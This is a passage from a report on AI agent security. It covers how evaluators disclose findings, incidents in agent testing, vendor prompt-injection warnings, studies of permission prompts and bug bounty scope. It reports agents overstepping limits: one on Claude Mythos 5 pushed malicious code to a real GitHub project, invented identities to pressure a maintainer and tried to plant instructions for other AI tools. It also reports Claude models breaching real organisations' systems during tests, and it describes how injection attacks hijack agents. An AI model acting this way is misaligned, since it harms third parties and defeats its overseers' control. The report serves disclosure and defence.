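OpenAI's system card, published with the release on 3 September, gave a more favourable comparison. Its opening summary describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that in OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour, against 73 for Sol. Both results can be right, because OpenAI simulated its employees' coding work and AISI ran a security exercise. But someone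 who read only the summary on release day would have learned that Astra behaved better than its predecessor, and not that a government tester had found the opposite in another setting.

The finding was out of public view for less than the full 25 days, because Socket, a software security company, had already described AISI's simulated attacks in early September. AISI's own full account, with its comparisons and caveats, came later.

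A developer can also publish an evaluator's findings in the system card, so that users have them at launch. The Astra card includes AISI's findings on how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning. AISI found that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but had too little time for a deep analysis and did not complete its tests of the model acting as an agent. The card includes these limits too. An evaluator that has to finish by launch day may have only preliminary results to report.

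The interval was shorter for the next model. On 1 December, AISI published its finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra had both taken control of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, again with safeguards off. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other conditions that made the attack easier, including the absence of human defenders. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks earlier, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, and said that AISI had tested a pre-release version. The British prime minister also received the findings before the public did.

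### AISI's 122 runs in July 2026

In the summer of 2026, AISI had to report a failure in its own testing. Its *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which agents built on seven models made 122 attempts at a hacking challenge. On 28 July, security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

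The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. The maintainer refused. The agent also attempted indirect prompt injection by trying to plant hidden instructions where it expected other people's AI coding tools to read them.

AISI counted 19 such actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). The other five models took none in 44 runs combined. These percentages don't reliably indicate how often the behaviour would recur, because most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent. Later agents also found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left on GitHub.

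AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. It did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it seem to the agent that the challenge could not be solved within the intended limits. Willison was surprised that AISI had not restricted the network, and said that without restrictions the attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising". AISI accepts that its design partly enabled the behaviour, but adds that the agent also acted this way in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompt does not fully explain it.

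AISI told GitHub before publishing anything, and the two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery, and said it intended to have METR conduct an independent review. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It published a post on its new security measures on 1 October and another on 23 October about why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

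### How long the incidents took to become public

Several other incidents in 2026 began while developers were testing their agents. In an assessment of its own cases, Anthropic describes four in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. Each prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and access was open. Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on 30 July. Anadolu Agency traced the faulty tests back to April in its report at the time, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

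The dates for the Hugging Face attack come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and from press accounts. A dash in the table means that the sources for this section don't give the date.

| Incident | Happened | Discovered | Notice to those affected | Public account | Delay from event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | Yes, date not given | Anthropic, September | More than 7 months |
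| Anthropic: three other breaches | From April | — | Yes, date not given | Anthropic, 30 July | 3 to 4 months for tests in April |
| OpenAI agents: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July | Hugging Face knew before OpenAI did | Hugging Face, 16 July | 3 to 5 days |
| AISI: 122 runs | 25–28 July | 28 July | GitHub, before publication | AISI, 4 August | 7 to 10 days |
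| OpenAI agent: Australian Medicare statistics portal | — | — | — | Australia's prime minister confirmed it in late September | Unknown |

Anthropic's four cases came from evaluations it regularly runs before releasing a model. AISI was comparing an old test network with a new one, not vetting a model for launch. The Hugging Face attack began in an internal OpenAI evaluation, which Apollo says took place much earlier in development than the usual final checks. Help Net Security lists the Medicare case among incidents that happened during testing but does not describe the test.

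Hugging Face disclosed its breach four days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. In the Anthropic and AISI cases, the organisation that ran the test made the disclosure. The longest delay was mainly in detection, which a publication deadline would not have sped up. The January breach went undetected until August, and Anthropic published it within about six weeks.

Preparing for an outside review helped Anthropic find that breach. Its July search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a group of tests that also had internet access, which it found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. METR's investigation covers all four breaches and has an initial term of eight weeks. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR.

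Anthropic's quick disclosure also included an explanation that it has since withdrawn. On 30 July, it called the three breaches closer to operational failures and wrote that Claude seemed to have believed it was in a simulation. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and were willing to risk harm to finish the task. It blames the earlier claim on its haste to disclose. A first notice can give the dates and the systems and people affected without explaining why the model acted as it did. Anthropic later released the full Mythos 5 transcript, which lets others test its explanation without special access.

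### Embedded evaluators after the September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring outside evaluators into the company with employee-like access. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI made a matching pledge, and OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". Later that month, both companies signed a White House accord that includes independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work.

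As of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating for strict control over publication despite their pledges, two people told Reuters. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR keeps this team's work separate even from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other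 projects.

METR has unusual freedom to publish, as the next table shows. The terms of its earlier pilot with Redwood at OpenAI come from CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

| Arrangement | Who decides on publication | Redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, limited access (SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | Anthropic must approve | — |
| Anthropic, wider access | The evaluator | Anthropic can require them; the evaluator can challenge them publicly |
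| Anthropic, employee-like access (METR) | METR, with no veto for Anthropic | Narrow categories; METR can question them publicly without revealing the text |
| METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI, July to August | Both sides agreed on a broad public summary | OpenAI could redact; the evaluators could not disclose the redactions |
| OpenAI's general practice, as it described it in October | OpenAI does not seek approval of the full text | OpenAI removes confidential information; evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions |

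Unless evaluators have the right to disclose a redaction, readers can't tell that anything is missing. In the OpenAI pilot, the company received a 61-page report, while the public got the summary 72 days after the work ended. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

An evaluator with full control over its conclusions may still be unable to show the evidence for them. On 5 November, METR published a report on how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, from a project that began before the embedded programme. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement in which the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions. He accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show competitors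 how to go faster. That argument is reasonable for research methods, but much weaker for a product flaw that the vendor has already fixed.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developer, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

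Critics say this falls short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but also thinks the agreements do not meet the pledge.

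Judging by ITPro's descriptions, none of the four projects is designed to test whether a finished OpenAI product follows instructions planted in a web page or an email. Their reports may show a good deal about how OpenAI trains and monitors its models, but people choosing a browser agent will still need other sources on prompt injection.

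## Writing the security warnings that users see

Few people who install an agent product will read its system card or an evaluator's report. They are more likely to see a vendor warning, perhaps on a help page or beside a switch in the settings. A vendor can use the warning to describe the risk so that people can decide whether to turn the product on, or to tell them how to act while they use it. It can also use the warning to state which problems it won't treat as flaws, or to make users responsible for any damage.

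Many warnings serve several of these purposes at once, and it's easy to mistake one for another. For example, "Use only with files you trust" sounds like advice, but the vendor can also cite it when a researcher reports an attack that used an untrusted file.

### What vendors write, and where they put it

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) is a support page for a Windows setting that gives an agent its own account and a separate workspace. Microsoft calls indirect prompt injection "cross-prompt injection", or XPIA. It warns that malicious content in a document or an on-screen element can override the agent's instructions and lead to "data exfiltration or malware installation". Most readers will find the mention of malware helpful, but not the acronym.

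The wording has softened since launch. In November 2025, Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users* quoted the page as telling people to "only enable this feature if you understand the security implications". The page now recommends reading the information and understanding the implications.

The controls have improved since the first preview. In that version, agents could read and change files in six folders, including Documents and Desktop, whenever the setting was on, and users could keep them out only by turning the whole feature off. In later preview builds, Windows shows a consent prompt, and the user can choose "always", "ask every time" or "never" for each agent. Only an administrator can turn on the main setting, which then applies to everyone who uses the computer, so the person who reads the warning may not be the one who later runs an agent.

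OpenAI puts some of its warnings next to the features they cover. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a standard "Elevated Risk" label for certain features of ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and the coding agent Codex. When a developer gives Codex access to the internet, the settings screen shows the label and explains what will change, what could go wrong and when access is appropriate.

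OpenAI plans to remove a label once it judges that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough for general use. Removing a label is therefore a security claim, but the announcement gives no attack success rate or other threshold that would justify it. According to its help page on the labels, OpenAI also offers the labelled features outside its standard representations and warranties. Users could easily miss this if they think the orange triangle only warns about hackers.

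Anthropic's help page for Cowork, its agent for general office work, listed five precautions in February 2026. The current version, *Use Claude Cowork safely*, lists ten. It now explains that an attack requires Claude both to read material from outside the sources the user trusts and to be able to take an action that could harm the user. The page also warns that computer use, in which Claude clicks and types on the user's screen, bypasses the permission checks on other tools. It still includes a line from launch: "Monitor Claude for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection."

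For the browser extension, Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* gives clearer limits. It strongly advises against using Claude to manage financial accounts, legal documents, medical information or work accounts with sensitive company data. It also advises against using Claude on sites with other people's personal information. Taken literally, this rules out almost any mailbox, and many users probably won't follow advice that excludes so much of what they want a browser agent for.

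Warnings for coding agents can assume more technical knowledge. In a contract document for customers in regulated fields, OpenAI warns that Codex faces prompt injection, malware and data theft when it works on the open internet. It recommends restricting Codex to internal sources or a list of trusted sites, which an administrator can do once for everybody. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, puts a warning in the name of the command option that turns off all approval prompts, "dangerously-skip-permissions". Users can hardly miss it, but in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, Willison (2026) admits that he habitually uses the option. He writes regularly about prompt injection, so a blunt, well-placed warning is clearly not enough to stop people.

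### Which jobs these warnings do

| Warning | Informs a choice | Tells the user how to act | Limits what counts as a flaw | Moves responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: agentic features | Yes, names data theft and malware | Explains how to restrict folders | Partly, in a separate post | Weakly, by asking users to understand the risk |
| OpenAI: Elevated Risk label | Yes, beside the feature | Usually, often through a link | No | Yes, excludes standard warranties |
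| OpenAI: Codex for regulated customers | Yes | Yes, restrict it to trusted sites | No | Partly, customers must keep health data out |
| Anthropic: Cowork | Yes, on a help page | Yes, ten precautions | No | Yes, for everything Claude does for the user |
| Anthropic: Claude in Chrome | Yes, on a help page | Yes, lists uses to avoid | No | Yes, for all browser actions |
| Anthropic: Claude Code option | Yes, in the option's name | No | No | No |

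Vendors seldom use these warnings to say what they will treat as a flaw, although researchers would benefit from knowing. The clearest example is Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), which describes the agent workspace as built on security boundaries that Microsoft will defend under its usual criteria for fixing flaws. An agent that broke out of the workspace would therefore be Microsoft's responsibility. It is less clear whether Microsoft would treat it as a flaw if planted text made an agent misuse a folder the user had shared with it, since the agent would not have to cross the boundary. When a vendor hasn't settled such cases in advance, it can more easily respond to a report by changing its documentation instead of publishing an advisory.

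Anthropic is much more explicit about responsibility. The Cowork page makes users responsible for all actions that Claude takes on their behalf, including messages, purchases and changes to data. Since February, Anthropic has added scheduled tasks and computer use to the list. The clause has no exception for an agent under an attacker's control. If a planted email caused Cowork to send a resignation letter, as happened with OpenAI's Atlas in testing, the clause would make the employee responsible for a letter she hadn't written or seen.

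Users should arguably bear some responsibility, because they choose which folders and accounts to connect, and a vendor can't know which of them hold secrets. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026), published around the time the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Cowork, noted that Anthropic leaves much of the work of using it securely to users. Users can't, however, inspect or retrain the model. A vendor that wants people to read its safety advice should at least keep the legal clause separate, so that the advice doesn't look like a disclaimer.

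### Changing the product instead of warning about it

A safe default protects people who never read the warning. Microsoft's agentic setting is off by default, and until an administrator turns it on, there is no workspace where a planted document could hijack a Windows agent. The protection ends once someone enables the feature, and by then a new user may have forgotten what she read about it.

An approval prompt lets the user allow or refuse an action before the product takes it. This can stop an attack even after the model has followed planted text, if the user understands the request and refuses it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and examined five commercial agents. It found that the commercial agents' main alternative to constant permission requests was an AI guardrail, whose decisions users can't easily inspect or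 always control. Anthropic's auto mode is a guardrail of this kind.

Vendors can also remove the tools that an attacker needs. OpenAI did this with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting it introduced in February 2026. The setting mainly prevents ChatGPT from sending data out, the last of the three capabilities in Willison's account of data theft. The table follows OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*.

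| Feature | What changes in Lockdown Mode | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT reads only stored copies of pages | A stored page can still contain planted text |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary replies or fetch them from the web | Uploads and image generation |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off | — |
| Canvas, a workspace for writing and code | Users can't let its code reach the network | Work that needs no network access |
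| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files for data analysis | Uploaded files, which may contain planted text |
| Apps on personal and self-serve business accounts | Blocks live access and changes to outside services where these conflict with its protections | Apps that don't conflict |
| Apps in managed workspaces | Administrators decide | Whatever they enable |
| Memory and conversation sharing | No change | Both, under their existing settings |
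| Codex | No change | Its existing network access |

The restriction on browsing works even if the model follows an attacker's instructions. Suppose an uploaded contract contains planted text telling ChatGPT to send the user's private notes to a website. ChatGPT may try, but it can't open the live site to deliver the notes. The same text could also make it misstate a term of the contract, which Lockdown Mode doesn't prevent. OpenAI acknowledges the risk of incorrect answers and says data could still leak through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques.

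Apps are probably the most important gap in Lockdown Mode for companies. OpenAI advises administrators not to allow changes through an app, even a trusted one, if an attacker might be able to see the result. An app that can send email to anyone would fail this test. An employee would see "Lockdown Mode" on her screen, but her protection would depend on what her administrator had enabled.

OpenAI has also made Lockdown Mode available to more users. According to SecurityBrief UK's *OpenAI unveils Lockdown Mode to counter prompt attacks* (2026), the first version was for a small group of likely targets, such as executives and security teams, on OpenAI's enterprise, education and healthcare plans. OpenAI began offering it to personal accounts in June. Personal account users can now switch it off for a single chat, which makes the restrictions easier to tolerate but also easier to drop when a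 task needs the web. TNW's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* called the setting a "pragmatic concession", since users give up functions to get the protection. Those functions include agent mode, which Lockdown Mode disables entirely.

### How people respond to warnings and prompts

The evidence on browser warnings is better than the evidence on agents' warnings. *Alice in Warningland*, a 2013 field study by Akhawe and Felt, covered more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's, but they continued past 70 per cent of Chrome's warnings about a faulty security certificate. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises later research, which found that a warning's presentation affects how people respond and that people pay less attention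 to warnings they see repeatedly.

A browser shows a malware warning when it detects a problem with a particular site, whereas the Cowork help page and the Elevated Risk label apply whether or not an attacker is present. People will usually ignore these general warnings and suffer no harm, so they have little reason to take the next warning seriously. The browser results may therefore overstate how well general warnings work.

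Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners about the permission requests that coding agents show before they act. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of these respondents, 47.7 per cent said they read the requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed them and 20.6 per cent approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The answers are self-reported, so people may have overstated how careful they are, and the researchers recruited many of the volunteers through their own contacts and social media.

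Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93 per cent. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless and a careful user would approve them too. Anthropic also found that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes, so they do push back when the question seems worth their time.

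To measure attention more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

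Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. A person and auto mode together would have blocked 943 of the 1,053, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers had no code of their own to protect and may have been less careful than they would be at work, but even if real users noticed three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half. Anthropic published the study to justify replacing the prompts, so an independent repeat would be useful.

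The automated check doesn't catch every attack either. In Apollo Research's tests with synthetic attacks, it missed 7 per cent even after Anthropic had strengthened it. These attacks were harsher than ordinary use, so the miss rate in ordinary use is probably different.

Uninformative prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a short command to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

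Plain language seems to help, but only to a limited extent. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people who did not work in software as they supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which exceeded the user's request. The assistant described each action, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, in ordinary words. The experiment had no attacker, so it measured whether people kept an agent to its task, not whether they could recognise prompt injection.

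One group approved or denied every action, and let through 40.3 per cent of the requests that went beyond the task. Some of these approvals were probably deliberate, since 88 per cent allowed the assistant to phone the airport and confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Without that action, the approval rate was 32 per cent. These people did far better than Anthropic's testers, but they saw only 18 prompts, in plain English, and had nothing else to do, so it is unclear which difference mattered most.

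Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive requests that reached them. The groups were small, and Yan recruited some of this group later than the others. Still, the result suggests that designers may not be able to avoid constant prompts by having users settle difficult questions in advance, because users can choose "ask" and then often approve the request when the prompt appears.

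### Can an ordinary user recognise a suspicious action?

When Cowork launched in January 2026, Willison objected that it was unfair to tell non-programmers to watch for signs of prompt injection. Critics of Microsoft's page raised a similar objection. Users can't judge whether they understand "the security implications" of an agent unless they know what planted text can make it do, and the people who most need the warning don't know this.

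The objection is stronger for attacks that stay hidden from the user, as the calendar invitation in Comet did and as most attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' competition were required to. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), a user study, reports that people become less willing to grant permissions after an agent makes mistakes. This suggests that people learn from what they see, but they can't learn this way from an attack that stays hidden.

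Even an attentive user may have too much to watch. In his first test of Cowork, Willison asked which of his unpublished drafts were closest to ready, and Claude ran 44 searches. The current product can also run scheduled tasks while the user's computer is off. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody can monitor these tasks in real time, and that Claude could act on planted instructions before the user notices.

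Anthropic gives more specific advice further down the Cowork page. It accepts that users can't check every command and suggests that they ask whether Claude is opening files or websites they didn't mention, or doing more than they requested. A non-technical user can answer these questions more easily than decide whether an action is "suspicious". However, an agent looking for a hotel will legitimately visit many sites the user didn't mention, so the questions will produce false alarms. They will also miss hidden attacks.

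The vendors don't rely only on their users' vigilance. Anthropic has made auto mode the default in many of its products. Microsoft requires agents to keep logs, which can show afterwards what an agent did. OpenAI argues that people should be free to decide whether to accept a risk that the industry hasn't solved, and offers Lockdown Mode to those who want less risk.

Willison gives Anthropic credit for honesty, because no vendor can guarantee that its filters will stop every future attack. A vendor that said nothing would leave users worse informed. His objection better supports warnings that ask people to do things they can do, such as limit an agent's access before it starts. Watching for an attack can be a last resort, but the evidence gives little reason to depend on it.

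Anthropic's Cowork page currently recommends switching to "Manually approve" for sensitive tasks, but describes the automatic screening of actions as part of "Automatically approve". If the Claude Code results carry over to Cowork, switching replaces automatic screening with manual review, which is the worse detector. A user who reviews five requests in one important task may do better than a tester facing dozens, and manual mode also lets her refuse actions she simply doesn't want. But a product could keep automatic screening on and also ask her about the few actions that are hard to undo.

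### A vague warning, rewritten

The line about suspicious actions doesn't explain when the danger arises or what could happen. A version for Cowork could read as follows:

> When Claude reads web pages, emails or files that other people wrote, hidden text in them can make it send out your documents, change your files or spend your money. Before you start, connect only the folder this task needs, and disconnect apps that can send messages or make payments unless the task needs them. Stop the task if Claude opens an account or a private file unrelated to your request. Our safeguards block most known attacks, but some may still succeed without any visible sign.

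The warning applies when Claude reads other people's material, which the user can check before she begins. It describes the consequences in words she already knows, so she doesn't need to learn the term "prompt injection". The main action is to limit what Claude can reach, because this still helps if she later stops paying attention. Stopping the task comes second because it depends on her noticing something. The last sentence is there because a normal-looking result doesn't prove that the task was safe.

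This text would be most useful beside the button that connects a folder or an app, where the user can still change her mind. It is longer than the original, so the product could show the first two sentences there and link to the rest. The clause on legal responsibility belongs in the terms of use, and a statement of what Anthropic will treat as a flaw in its security policy, where a researcher would look before filing a report.

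## Reporting a flaw to the vendor

Someone who finds that planted text can hijack an agent may struggle to get the vendor to accept the report. Many vendors give no address for security reports, and some exclude reports about anything they regard as the model's behaviour. An attack that works only some of the time can also look to the vendor like the finder's mistake.

Suppose a researcher is testing Wren, a fictional browser agent, on her own mailbox. She asks it to list her unpaid invoices, and it also forwards a bank statement to an address hidden in one of the invoices. Before she investigates further, she needs to know where to report this and whether the vendor accepts such reports.

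### Finding the channel and checking the scope

Someone reporting a flaw can look for a security page on the vendor's website, a security.txt file (a standard file that lists security contacts), or an entry on a bounty platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. For *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) searched these places for the policies of 264 AI vendors, taken from product lists by the market analyst Gartner. They found no reporting channel at 96 vendors (36 per cent). Another 40 per cent ran a bug bounty, and 16 per cent accepted reports without paying for them. The remaining 21 vendors gave only an email address or a similar contact.

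Only 18 per cent of the 264 vendors that Piao and colleagues studied mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Companies that develop models did better, as 48 per cent mentioned AI and only 8 per cent had no reporting channel. The researchers sorted all the vendors into three groups.

| Group | Vendors | Approach to AI reports | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | State which AI problems they accept, or offer a separate channel for them | Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI |
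| Silent | 115 | Accept security reports but have not updated their policies for AI | Cursor, Zoom, Samsung |
| Restrictive | 103 | 96 have no channel, and 7 refuse AI reports | Tripadvisor, Nubank |

In the proactive group, nine vendors encouraged reports of AI problems and explained what they wanted, 29 mostly added AI products or flaws to an existing list, and eight directed AI problems to a separate channel that paid nothing.

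A vendor whose policy has no rules on AI may still act on a report. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, had no such rules but had patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. If the policy of Wren's vendor doesn't cover AI, the researcher should still report the problem and describe its effect in ordinary security terms.

The way vendors define their scope also favours this approach. The table shows how many times policies included or excluded some common problems. Counts are safer than percentages here because the paper's introduction and body give different percentages for some of these problems.

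| Problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

At most 14 of the 264 vendors had a stated position on prompt injection. None of the policies excluded unauthorised access to data, which is what the researcher saw when Wren forwarded the bank statement. "Wren sends a user's bank statement to a stranger" is therefore a better title for her report than "Prompt injection in Wren". But these counts describe written policies, so a vendor may still reject a well-titled report.

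Vendors gave several reasons for excluding AI problems. Eight said the problem had no demonstrable security impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five cited problems that nobody could reproduce consistently, four accepted the risk as low, and two said they could not patch the problem directly. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* adds that jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session and that the company finds it hard to tell one from another, which matters when only the first reporter gets paid.

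Some of these reasons are weaker for indirect prompt injection. The attacker plants text that exposes someone else's data, so the harm goes beyond the attacker's own session. These attacks are still hard to reproduce reliably and have no direct patch, but reporting how many attempts succeeded can help with reproducibility, and the vendor can often address the flaw outside the model.

### What the main agent vendors accept now

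Piao and colleagues' data end in August 2025, and some major vendors have since changed their rules. The study counted OpenAI among the eight vendors with a separate, unpaid channel for AI problems, but in March, OpenAI (2026) opened a safety bounty that covers agents hijacked by an attacker's text. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* lists Atlas and Codex among the products covered, with payments of up to $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems if the report recommends a fix.

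Google started a separate reward programme for AI products in October 2025. Google staff admitted that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear" before then, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. SecurityWeek reports a top reward of $20,000, before bonuses, for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product.

| Vendor | Position on hijacked agents | Relevant exclusions | Date of rules |
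|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Accepts them if the attack works at least half the time | Jailbreaks | March 2026 |
| Google | Accepts attacks that change or steal a victim's data | Content violations, which go to other channels | October 2025 |
| Microsoft, for Copilot | Can accept them if they affect someone other than the attacker | Attacks that affect only the attacker; flaws in OpenAI's model | May 2026 |
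| Anthropic | Does not name prompt injection; accepts flaws in its code and infrastructure | Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations | May 2026 |

Anthropic's position is the hardest of the four to interpret. A flaw like the forged click in Claude for Chrome clearly belongs in its public bounty, because the missing check was in the code. If a planted email made Cowork send out a file, the finder would have to argue that this was a security flaw and not an issue with the model's responses. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* wouldn't resolve that question, since it covers only jailbreaks of one set of safety filters.

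Under its bounty rules, Anthropic pays $100, at its discretion, for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation. Users may then get a new warning instead of a fix. Another rule makes users responsible if they let Claude Code edit files automatically and other software then runs those files.

A finder can also report a problem that is in scope and still earn nothing. Anthropic was working on a broader fix for ways around Claude Code's permission prompts and warned that it would probably close new reports of such bypasses as duplicates. Microsoft similarly excludes types of flaw for which it is already investigating broad fixes. One general fix is often better than many small ones, but outsiders can't always tell which fixes are under way. Asking the vendor before spending weeks on testing may save the finder some wasted work.

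### What safe harbour covers

Anti-hacking laws can be broad enough to cover people who test a product with good intentions. Safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found this promise in 67 per cent of policies that mention AI and 18 per cent of the others. In total, about 54 of the 264 vendors, or one in five, offer it. Vendors with more developed policies tend both to mention AI and to offer safe harbour, so the first probably doesn't cause the second.

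A vendor's bounty and its promise of legal protection can cover different research. Under its security bounty rules, OpenAI does not pay for most problems with model behaviour but extends safe harbour to research on them. Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action over research that follows its policy, but decides in its "sole determination" whether the researcher acted in good faith. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) also excludes adversarial testing of models, so a researcher whose injection test resembles model testing may be unsure whether the promise protects her.

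A vendor needs to be able to act against someone who uses research as a cover for theft or blackmail. But Anthropic already explicitly excludes extortion and threats, so it could share the decision on whether a researcher acted in good faith without protecting blackmailers. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for companies on its platform, argues that the company and the researcher should try to agree on borderline cases and look to common practice if they can't.

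The more important limit is that a vendor can't make commitments for other companies. If the researcher connects Wren to another company's calendar, Wren's vendor can't stop that company from suing her. OpenAI tells people who test MCP, a common way to connect agents to outside tools, to comply with the terms of any third party involved. GitHub addresses part of this problem by sharing a report's substance with an affected third party only after that party promises not to take legal action against the researcher. It also asks for her written permission before revealing her identity.

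A vendor's promise doesn't bind prosecutors either. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen of HackerOne says the department's wording doesn't necessarily cover all AI research.

HackerOne (2026) introduced a separate safe harbour for AI research in January. Companies that adopt it authorise tests of model behaviour, including attempts to get past safety measures, and commit to supporting researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised work. Companies have to opt in, whereas HackerOne's older statement for ordinary security research applies to new programmes by default. Adopting the AI version doesn't widen a programme's scope, so a company could still refuse to pay for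 a jailbreak that it has promised not to sue over.

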